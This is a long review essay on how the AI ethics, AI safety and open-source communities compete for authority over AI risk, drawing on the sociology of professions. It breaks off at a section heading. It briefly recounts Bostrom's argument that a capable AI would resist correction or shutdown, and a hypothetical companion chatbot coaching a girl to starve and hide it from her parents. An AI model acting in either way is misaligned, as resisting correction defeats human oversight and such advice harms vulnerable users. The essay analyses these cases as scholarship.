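# How AI ethics, AI safety and open-source communities contest authority over AI risk

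## What does it mean for a group of experts to claim a problem as its own?

Three loosely organised communities disagree about what makes artificial intelligence dangerous and what to do about it. The AI ethics community studies fairness, accountability and the harms that deployed systems already cause. The AI safety community works on keeping increasingly capable AI under control and on preventing catastrophe, including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. The open-source community holds that developers should release AI models openly. Most of the models it defends are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because their parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) are public. Many of the disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

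Each community wants legislators, companies and the public to accept its account of AI risk. Sociologists have studied such contests for decades, mostly among doctors, lawyers and scientists. Most of the concepts that help here come from Andrew Abbott, who wrote about professions, and Thomas Gieryn, who wrote about the boundaries of science.

### Jurisdiction and settlement

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott argued that the history of the professions is a history of disputes over work. He used "jurisdiction" to mean a group of experts' recognised claim to diagnose and treat a kind of problem. Experts earn jurisdiction by being able to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". Abbott called these three steps diagnosis, inference and treatment, and Waring and Martin (2025) apply his formula to hospital work in *Muscling in and Making Space*. For example, a doctor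 identifies a disease from a patient's symptoms, works out its likely course in that patient, and prescribes treatment.

Inference matters most when the case is unclear. Once a profession reduces its reasoning to rules, lower-paid workers can follow them, and the profession's claim to the work weakens. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of Abbott's book of the same name, says that library cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, passed to clerical staff because it was codified. Abbott also used abstract knowledge to distinguish professions from other occupations. Many occupations defend their area of work, but only a profession can use its abstractions "to annex new areas" and treat them as its proper work.

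*Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006) uses Abbott's account of professions to describe how American lawyers and accountants fought for a long time over who should do which work. In that account, professions form a linked system that a new technology, a new law or a social movement can disturb, either by creating a problem that no group yet owns or by weakening the control of the group that does. Neighbouring groups then try to claim the problem, as the temperance movement did when it took alcoholism from doctors. When the United States introduced federal income tax early in the twentieth century, lawyers, accountants and tax advisers all went after the new work. Lawyers already had more business than they could handle, so they let accountants take the computations and kept the parts that required legal judgment.

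Groups press such claims in three arenas, usually in the same order. They start in the workplace by doing the job, often for clients whom the incumbents neglect. They then try to persuade the public that their way of thinking suits the problem. Once they have public support, they can seek legal protection. The accountants' main argument was what Nnona calls reduction, the claim that a new problem is essentially a version of one the group already solves. They said that preparing a tax return took the same skills as preparing a financial statement. Later they added a gradient argument, that a group able to handle the extreme cases (here, tax litigation) can surely handle the milder ones.

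By the late 1990s accountants wanted to share firms and fees with lawyers. In July 2000 a commission of the American Bar Association recommended allowing this, but the association's House of Delegates rejected the idea the same month. State bars kept debating it until late 2001, when the Enron accounting scandal wrecked the accountants' credibility and ended their push.

A dispute comes to rest in what Abbott called a settlement. One profession may win full jurisdiction, as doctors traditionally had over the prescribing of medicines. Full jurisdictions are scarce, though, and most disputes end in one of five limited settlements, which Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, set out:

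- Subordination: the incumbent keeps control and gives a lower group a place under it. Nurses came to work under physicians in this way, although Florence Nightingale had envisaged nursing as a free-standing profession that would run hospitals.
- Intellectual jurisdiction: one group controls the knowledge and lets others practise with it. In Britain a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses may write a protocol for supplying a named medicine, which an individual nurse then applies to patients.
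- Division of labour: the groups split the work into parts that depend on each other and have equal standing, as American lawyers and accountants did with tax.
- Advisory jurisdiction: the weakest form, in which a group gains a right to interpret or partly modify what another does on its own territory. A hospital chaplain who counsels a family about ending treatment stands in this relation to the doctor.
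- Client differentiation: different practitioners serve different people. English physicians once concentrated on the middle and upper classes and left the rest to surgeons and apothecaries.

Professions can divide the same task differently in different places. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found nurses prescribing medicines in seven countries, independently in some settings and under a physician's supervision in others. Nurses appeared to gain wider prescribing rights where the pressure for change came from concern about efficiency. If so, what nurses and physicians know explains only part of the outcome, because nurses' knowledge does not vary that much between countries.

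Incumbents also shape the outcome through the work they are willing to give up. Waring and Martin interviewed 33 people at national level and 36 in nine British hospitals about how geriatricians tried to join in the surgical care of older patients. Surgeons resisted at first; one said, "It's not for them to manage the surgery". The geriatricians became involved by showing that they could reduce medical risks and by taking on care before and after the operation, which surgeons valued less and were ready to delegate. The lead geriatrician at each hospital suggested whom to interview, so the sample may favour the geriatricians, which makes the finding that they made only modest gains more believable.

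### Boundary-work

Abbott's groups fight over who does the work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) looked at how scientists describe themselves when their authority is at stake. He asked how they separate science from everything else in practice, in front of the public and the politicians who fund them. He set aside philosophers' long search for a criterion that would separate the two, such as Karl Popper's proposal that a scientific theory must be one that observation could refute. Boundary-work is Gieryn's name for drawing a line between real experts and others to gain or protect authority. He describes three uses of it and gives a case for each.

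Expansion is the attempt to gain territory that others hold. The physicist John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, faced two obstacles. The first was the Church, which held power over education and claimed successes in the natural world. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall encouraged a test, which nobody ran, that would compare one hospital's death rates before and after the country prayed for it. The second obstacle was engineers, because many Britons believed that practical men had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science.

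Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the Church, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*, when he argued against the engineers. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. He chose whichever one excluded his current rival from science.

Expulsion means removing rivals who also claim to be scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists led by George Combe said they could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and until about 1820 much of the public took them for scientists. The city's anatomists replied that religious and political ambitions had corrupted the phrenologists' judgment, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they appealed to popular opinion rather than to people with training. Combe answered that the so-called experts had made up their minds beforehand, and told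 audiences to observe nature for themselves. The anatomists won, and Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, while the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed phrenology on its programme.

The remaining use is to protect autonomy. In the early 1980s, American officials wanted to restrict the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. The National Academy of Sciences responded with a 1982 report on scientific communication and national security. It distinguished basic research from the technology that others build with it, and defended open publication of the research.

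Gieryn (1998), in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, examined further episodes, including cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criterion that always separates science from non-science. In a young field such as AI risk, appeals to "real science" therefore seldom settle who belongs, because someone still has to choose which features of science count, and people usually choose the ones that favour them.

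### Cooperation, and expertise without experts

Rival groups also work together, sometimes without agreeing on much. In 1989, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for an idea or thing that different groups use but understand differently. They studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where professional zoologists relied on amateur collectors for specimens, field notes and maps. The amateurs wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and the zoologists wanted material for theories about evolution. A labelled specimen served both purposes as long as everyone followed the same rules for collecting and labelling.

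An outside audit of an AI model could serve the same way. One auditor might look for discrimination and another for dangerous capabilities. But whoever designs the audit form decides what gets written down. Isto Huvila raised this objection in 2011 after studying archaeological reports, arguing that making a boundary object is always to some degree an exercise of power.

In a 2013 article on the rise in autism diagnoses, Gil Eyal distinguished experts, the people who claim a jurisdiction, from expertise, the whole network of people, instruments, concepts and institutions that gets a task done. Abbott's theory tends to conflate the two. Parents of autistic children held no professional title, but they worked with sympathetic psychologists and therapists to build new ways of observing and treating autism, which spread because other people could use them. Unlike a profession, which guards its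 jurisdiction by keeping others out, a network of expertise can grow stronger by giving its tools away. Open-source developers fit Eyal's picture better than Abbott's because they rarely claim a title and often publish what they make.

### How well the theory fits AI

None of the three AI communities requires a licence or specific training, or has a monopoly over any task. Anyone can call themselves an AI ethicist or AI safety researcher, and one person can belong to two or all three communities. Abbott's account still largely fits them, because he defines a profession by its abstract knowledge rather than by certificates. The spread of capable AI created a problem that no established profession owned, the kind of vacancy Abbott described, and several groups moved to fill it with different diagnoses and treatments.

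They also argue by reduction, much as the accountants did. Each group presents its rivals' problem as part of its own. An AI safety researcher can describe a biased hiring system as another machine that does not do what its designers intended. An AI ethics researcher can treat talk of catastrophe as another case of companies escaping responsibility for what they sell. An open-source advocate can argue that a model is software like any other, and that software improves when many people can inspect it.

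Abbott's theory is better at predicting where contests will break out than who will win them. The 2019 review attributes this to the theory's many variables and its lack of a formula for weighing them. Unclear membership is a further difficulty. Everyone knows whom a settlement between surgeons and geriatricians binds, but no organization can sign for the AI ethics community, so if some of its members accept a compromise, the others can go on fighting.

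Employers matter more in AI than Abbott's theory allows. He focused on competition between professions, whereas other sociologists of the professions, such as Eliot Freidson, put more weight on relations with the state, clients and the owners of capital. A few companies own the frontier models and employ many of the people who study them. A researcher who falls out with one of these employers may lose access to the models they study, unless those models are open-weight.

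A group's claim to a problem is also stronger when it can show that its methods work. The geriatricians gained ground by showing better results on patients. AI ethics researchers can sometimes do something similar by measuring a system's errors before and after a repair. Nobody can show that a measure prevented a catastrophe that has never happened. AI safety researchers therefore have to argue from theory, experiments on present models and analogy, all of which rivals can dispute more easily than a death rate.

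A proposal by the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) shows what a full professional claim would look like. Sharma would require AI engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. They would complete standardised training, prove their competence, and then follow binding technical and ethical standards. Tribunals of their peers would investigate complaints and could end a career. Sharma opens with the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of medical AI tools within months. Researchers who later evaluated them found basic errors in training and testing, and concluded that none was ready for patients. Under the proposal, a licensed engineer could refuse an order to ship such a product on the ground that obeying would be malpractice.

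Sharma reports that another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts the field is ready for a professional standard of care because it is too young and agrees on too little. Sharma replies that this immaturity is the reason to professionalise, since a profession would force the field to settle its standards. That is persuasive for mistakes that engineers already recognise, but much less so where people disagree about what counts as harm. The three communities would carry their dispute into the committee that wrote the binding standards. Engineers would hold the licence in any case, which might leave many ethics and safety researchers with an advisory jurisdiction at best.

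A group doesn't need a formal licence to do boundary-work, and people who build AI do it as readily as their critics. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) draws on interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors in New York's AI scene. They distinguished their work from that of the "hype-beasts" in San Francisco, while drawing on the same visions of AI's transforming power and profiting from them. The contrast lent their local scene legitimacy and made investing in it seem virtuous. The interviews are good evidence of how these New Yorkers distinguish themselves from San Francisco, but because they record only New Yorkers' views, they are poor evidence of whether people there really exaggerate more.

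Gieryn warned in his 1983 article that it would be too simple to treat Tyndall's shifting descriptions of science as fictions that served scientists' interests, because science really is both empirical and theoretical. In the Edinburgh dispute over phrenology, the anatomists had reputations and posts to protect, and Combe had prison reforms to promote, but neither fact bears on whether Combe was right that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton did experiments and found the opposite about its size, and Combe then called phrenology an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. The anatomists' victory did not make all of phrenology false either, and physiologists later adopted some of the ideas of its founder, Franz Joseph Gall. Similarly, a community may stand to gain money, status or market share from what it says about the danger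 of AI, but showing why it makes a claim does not show that the claim is false.

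## What does each community say the problem is?

### AI safety

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the worry behind AI safety to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more efficient. The modern field began later, outside universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's leading researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field.

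The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known illustration in 2003: a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else, including people, to make them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the general argument. Whatever an agent's final goal is, it will usually be better able to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction. On this view, the danger is a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal, and the solution is to learn how to specify goals and keep control before such machines exist.

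Most academics thought this was fringe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues wrote while at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, made the subject easier to take seriously because its argument did not depend on superintelligence. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The paper listed five problems of this kind that researchers could study in existing systems.

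*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) places a landmark meeting on safe AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI followed in August 2016, and several thousand researchers signed the principles from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) noted that the field still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at the large machine-learning conferences. Much of its discussion takes place on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

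Much of the money for AI safety work outside the AI companies comes from donors close to effective altruism, the movement to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By Transformer's count, it had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research employ some of the field's researchers, but many others work for the AI companies whose products they fear. Émile Torres, a former member of the movement who now criticises it, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic drew on the same ideas about superintelligence as the safety field.

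In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), an ethnography of the AI safety community, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how members develop and spread ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the very long-term future and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its recruiting and research reinforce each other. A student meets the ideas in a campus reading group, takes career advice from the same network, joins an AI company, and then reads and discusses safety research on the forums where the community began. Because members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, Ahmed and her colleagues expected the community's influence to last.

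Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field through the FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors took its grants to buy themselves out of a term's teaching without asking what larger project the money served. FTX went bankrupt that November. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would dissolve within a year, but it grew, so it can't have depended only on one donor's money.

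*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues as a warning about monoculture, because the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It adds that the ethnography sets no standard that safety research ought to meet. The ethnography also covers the places where researchers most visibly form a community, so it can't show how much safety research happens elsewhere. The ethnography appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's two editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers, which is similar to a practice that critics fault in AI safety.

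The same criticism also comes from people who share the field's worries. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding mainstream venues, one of which is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Transformer cites language researchers who complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods, and a group of scientists who compare research on scheming AI with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which enthusiasts read too much into what their animals did. Safety researchers respond that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest take about three months. The field also looks less closed in its publications than on its forums. A reader of Transformer objected that most graduates of MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers,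 publish at a main conference, and *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, uses collaboration networks to show that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies.

### AI ethics

AI ethics in its present form grew largely out of measurements of systems already in use. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program that estimated patients' health risks. Ratti explains in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that the program took spending on health care as a sign of illness. Spending is a useful sign only for people who can get care, and the program rated Black patients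 as healthier than equally sick White patients.

In both cases, the faults lie in the data, in what the designers chose to measure, and in the institutions that applied the result to people with little power to object. Neither case involves losing control of a machine. The remedies for these faults are independent audits, repairs, legal rights for those affected, and sometimes not using the system at all.

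*Gender Shades* appeared in 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now called FAccT. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began the same year, so the ethics community had its own venues while safety researchers were still meeting in workshops. The AI Now Institute opened in New York in November 2017. Universities and charitable foundations pay for much of the work, and for a time the large technology companies employed prominent ethics teams.

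Gebru helped lead one of those teams at Google. In November 2020 managers told her to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying. In early December Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she said she had been fired. The paper came out at FAccT the following spring. A year after leaving, Gebru used foundation money to start the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where researchers could study AI without an AI company's permission. For many in the community, the episode confirmed that a company will not pay for criticism of its main product. Ratti draws the more practical lesson that ethicists inside companies need to know how organisations work, because they must persuade colleagues to accept limits that may cost money.

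Ratti argues that AI ethics has not yet become a discipline with its own questions, methods and good practices. Clinical ethics has textbooks and standard training, whereas AI ethics has an association and occasional summer schools. Ratti distinguishes three activities that are all called AI ethics. "Ethics and AI" means judging a system's outputs and purposes against existing moral commitments, which requires law and philosophy but little technical skill. "Ethics in AI" means building a commitment such as privacy into the system, which requires engineering. "Ethics of AI" means studying how a system and its surroundings change each other, as when a diagnostic program alters the relation between doctor and patient, which requires social science. Ratti says no AI ethicist can reasonably claim to cover all three.

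This also explains some of the criticism the field gets. Critics call its principles toothless because an engineer can't apply "justice" to a line of code. Ratti replies that principles are meant to be weighed, like the clauses of a constitution, and that other people can turn them into rules later. Ratti chose the literature without a formal method, so the scheme is more useful for showing what kinds of work the field includes than how common each kind is. AI safety is not much more clearly defined, since it ranges from proofs about imaginary agents to work on image classifiers.

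*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists. It reports that technologists had granted some legitimacy to ethics work based on automation and measurement, but not to work based on lived experience. Engineers already respected the kind of evidence found in Buolamwini and Gebru's table of error rates.

### Open source

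The open-source community brings to AI a moral and a practical argument from its founding texts, which were about software in general. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, announced the GNU project in 1983 to create an operating system that anyone could run, study, change and share. He believed users were owed these freedoms. In 1998 a more business-minded group adopted the name "open source" and stressed a practical advantage, which Eric Raymond had summed up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In AI, the moral argument is about who controls a technology that everybody depends on, and the practical one is that outsiders find faults the owner misses or hides.

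Hugging Face became the main site where developers share models and data. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had kept closed. Its members thought that safety researchers outside the companies needed models whose inner workings they could examine. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory for people who want to work on AI safety, lists EleutherAI as a grassroots collective with "a strong focus on alignment" (making AI systems act as people intend).

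Meta brought a much larger budget. It offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the parameters within about a week. That July it released Llama 2 for commercial use under a licence with some restrictions, which is one reason people dispute whether such models are open source. Chinese companies then took a leading role. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under a permissive licence in January 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen models became another common base for other developers' work.

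The open-source community agrees less about the problem than the AI ethics and AI safety communities do. Its members mostly agree that the danger is a few companies or governments controlling AI, and that the remedy is to spread the technology widely. But volunteers, start-ups and Meta want openness for different reasons, and a company can keep its next model closed if its interests change.

### One chatbot, three diagnoses

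Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model, turns it into a companion app and puts it in an app store. A fifteen-year-old girl asks the app how to lose weight quickly, and it explains how to eat almost nothing and hide this from her parents.

An AI ethics researcher would look first at the company, which put a product in front of children without testing it on the questions they ask, and probably tuned it to keep them talking. The model learned from a web full of diet advice aimed at girls, so the researcher infers that the harm will fall mostly on users who are already vulnerable, and that an average score across all users could look fine. The researcher would hold the company responsible through an independent audit before launch, a duty to report incidents and a right to sue. Some would also ask whether anyone should sell artificial friends to fifteen-year-olds.

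An AI safety researcher is struck that the model complied even though its developer presumably trained it to refuse such requests. Either the refusals were shallow, or the app company removed them, which anyone with the parameters can do cheaply. If developers can't make this model reliably withhold diet advice, the researcher reasons, they can't rely on the same methods when a later model can explain how to make a pathogen. So the researcher wants better training methods, tests for dangerous abilities before release, and no public release of the most capable models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

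An open-source developer would blame the app, because the model is a general component, the same advice can be found with a web search, and closed chatbots fail too. The best-known lawsuits by parents over teenagers' suicides, against Character.AI and OpenAI, concern closed systems. The developer would measure marginal risk, the harm that open release adds to what was already possible. Openness also makes the problem easier to fix, since any researcher can download the model, reproduce the conversation and publish a filter. The developer would therefore regulate the sale of companion apps and not the model.

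Some of these claims can be tested. An investigator could put the girl's question to the original model, the company's altered version and several closed rivals. If the original refused and the altered version answered, the developer's training was adequate until someone removed it. That would support both the ethics researcher's case against the company and the safety researcher's case against release. If every system gave the same answer, the open-source developer's point about marginal risk would look strong. But a filter published afterwards protects only the users of apps that install it.

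No experiment would settle which remedy is best. A legislature could combine the proposals by auditing the app, funding better training methods and leaving most models open. The main conflict is over the most capable models, because the safety researcher wants to prevent their release and the open-source developer wants to protect it.

### Whose word is "safety"?

Nobody has settled whether the girl's case is a matter of AI safety, and the answer affects who gets grants and who sits on government panels. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026) still describes safety in AI as a disputed concept, and mentions critics who think present systems cannot be used safely.

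*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an account by a long-standing member of the existential-risk community, says that the community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to gain respectability, because the term covered problems such as self-driving car crashes as well as human extinction. This worked so well that researchers with no interest in extinction began to call themselves safety researchers, and some of the original group coined "AI existential safety" to give their subject a separate name again.

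By 2024 Yudkowsky was objecting to how broadly the term "AI safety" was used. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), he says that stopping AI from killing everyone and stopping banks from making unfair loans are different projects that need different names, and he suspects researchers on bias of widening the term to suppress work on extinction. In the same article, Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, says instead that academics and company trust-and-safety teams had always used the term broadly and that Britain's new AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow it. According to the insider account, the existential-risk side widened the term first, which undercuts Yudkowsky's suspicion.

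In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the field broadly. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They contrast this with two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophe from future systems and the other to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They judge the definitions by how well each explains why the field's typical projects belong together, and by how much adopting it would reduce harm.

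They have a strong case on explanation. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, and work on interpreting or hardening models applies to both. Defining safety by catastrophe would arbitrarily leave out much of what safety researchers do, while defining it by engineering would leave out Bostrom's work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is weaker. They imagine a research community that ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent, and conclude that it would prevent more harm than one that favours work on catastrophes or engineering. That is close to true by definition. Real communities don't know how much harm each project can be expected to prevent, and ethics and safety researchers disagree about exactly that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe would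 not rank highest, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at ten per cent would hardly accept this. Under their definition, researchers would argue about whose work should take priority instead of who belongs in the field. That may still be progress, because they would have to give reasons for their rankings.

If AI safety means work that aims to reduce harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, an ethics researcher could claim a place on any safety panel, and an existential-risk researcher would lose automatic priority. The girl's case would count as a safety problem without further argument. Some AI ethics work would still fall outside the definition because it doesn't aim to reduce harm, including work on whether a company should hold so much power at all, or on justice for people already harmed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want AI companies to merge their ethics and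 safety teams.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted 383 papers by the kind of risk each addressed. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers by following citations from eleven influential works, and narrowed 2,783 results to the final set. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noisy data and outliers, followed by lack of monitoring. The smallest, undesirable behaviour, included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older safety work of fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and that equating it with existential risk puts off researchers, misleads the public and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the extinction forecasts.

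The review's count depends on where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked. A search for "robust" was bound to find many engineers, although each paper also had to give safety as a motive. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as they acknowledge. Those forums were a main site for the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues. The ethnography found a close-knit movement worried about catastrophe, while the review found a spread-out branch of engineering. They can both be right because they sampled different parts of the field. The review supports an engineer's claim to have worked on AI safety without ever having thought about extinction.

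Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the same engineering tradition but decline to recommend a definition. In safety science, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the way words like "bullying" and "trauma" come to cover more. In AI, "safety" has expanded sideways to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and downwards to milder harms, such as low mood or dependence on a chatbot. By the safety-science definition, the girl's case would count as a safety problem if she fell seriously ill, but probably not if the app only made her miserable.

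Fearnley and Habli argue that using the word "safety" more widely has benefits, since it prompts developers to say which harms they have considered and why the remaining risk is acceptable. It also causes disputes. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". In Fearnley and Habli's history, both the ethics and the existential-risk communities are newcomers to the word, so neither can easily accuse the other of taking it. But someone who started the history with Yudkowsky's early essays would see only the concern with bias as stretching the word's meaning.

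Wang argues that the word "safety" is useful because it is vague. Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, something that different groups use for different ends, as collectors and zoologists did with museum specimens. The 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, both set out to make AI safe. The blueprint aimed to protect people from discrimination and from failures in ordinary use, while the bill aimed to prevent mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, jobs and biological weapons under the same heading. Such a broad word lets a politician claim everyone's support and lets each group claim that the policy is about its own problem. But collectors and zoologists had agreed on how to label a specimen, and officials have no comparable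 agreement on which kind of safety to fund when the budget runs short.

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, advises people concerned with present harms not to adopt the label "AI safety" at all. Chen, policy director at the New York research institute Data & Society, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the Truman administration, which presented protection of Black Americans from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the police look legitimate, and that reformers ended up improving procedures while the prison population grew. Chen fears that activists who accept the language of AI safety will similarly win audits and reporting rules but lose the means to object to constant surveillance or the weakening of workers.

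A single analogy can't show that this will happen, and Chen grants that AI should be safe and that many people are making it safer. If ethics researchers follow the advice and stay away from bodies with "safety" in their names, others will decide what those bodies test. But by staying out, researchers can argue that the girl's companion app should not exist, however well it scores on an audit, which is hard to argue from inside a safety institute.

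## How separate are the communities, and can they work together?

Chen advised people concerned with present harms to keep their distance from AI safety. Two pairs of researchers have since used published papers to try to measure how separate the ethics and safety communities already are. Both studies leave out the open-source community, whose members often publish code and models instead of papers.

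### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the main machine-learning meetings. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "disparate impact" for ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

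Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant the paper was purely safety, 0 purely ethics, and anything in between mixed. They scored each author the same way across all of that author's papers. They then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

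Their main result concerns homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, measured here as the share of lines that join two authors from the same field. That share was 83.1 per cent. Of the lines involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent joined two safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. (The overall figure is higher than both because a line between the fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' figures.) If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about half the lines would have joined authors from the same field.

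Roytburg and Miller's description of the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" can't be right. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 per cent are mixed, 27 per cent pure safety and 22 per cent pure ethics. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, because its keywords would make at least one of them mixed, so homophily among pure authors alone would be 100 per cent by definition.

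The three percentages also fit together exactly if the network has only two groups. For every line between the fields, there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 lines, or 83.1 per cent, fall within a field. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have put at least some mixed authors in one group or the other, though they do not explain how. Two people who both publish in both fields, but slightly more in safety, could then count as safety researchers staying within their own field.

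The mixed group is also hard to interpret, because the safety list includes "validation" and "explainability" and the ethics list includes "transparency". A fairness researcher who mentions validating a method is therefore counted as mixed without having worked on safety. The 51 per cent figure probably overstates how many researchers work in both fields, and the 83.1 per cent figure probably overstates how many keep to one.

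To rule out chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two randomised versions of it (null models). One shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors, and the other redrew the co-authorship links while keeping each author's number of co-authors. Homophily, the tendency to work with people who share one's label, was significantly higher in the real network than in either. But the labels come from the papers, and co-authors share a paper's keywords, which pushes them towards the same label. Shuffling removes that effect, so the comparison overstates how much researchers prefer co-authors from their own community.

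The null models weaken another of the study's claims more. According to its abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. The detailed results count authors instead of papers, and show that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels, the figure is 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors rather than from the division between the fields.

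When Roytburg and Miller removed the hundred best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1 per cent of bridging authors fell to zero. That top 1 per cent is about 46 people, most of whom were presumably among the hundred removed, and the share also fell to zero in the randomised networks. A blogger, bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, took the study to mean that the two communities lose all connection without the top 1 per cent, but the figure covers only the paths that run through those authors.

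They found that 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, so at that range an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to have a link to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. Safety therefore looks like a fairly close community and ethics more like a collection of small groups, which fits Ratti's view that AI ethics has not yet become a discipline.

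### How often papers engage with the other field

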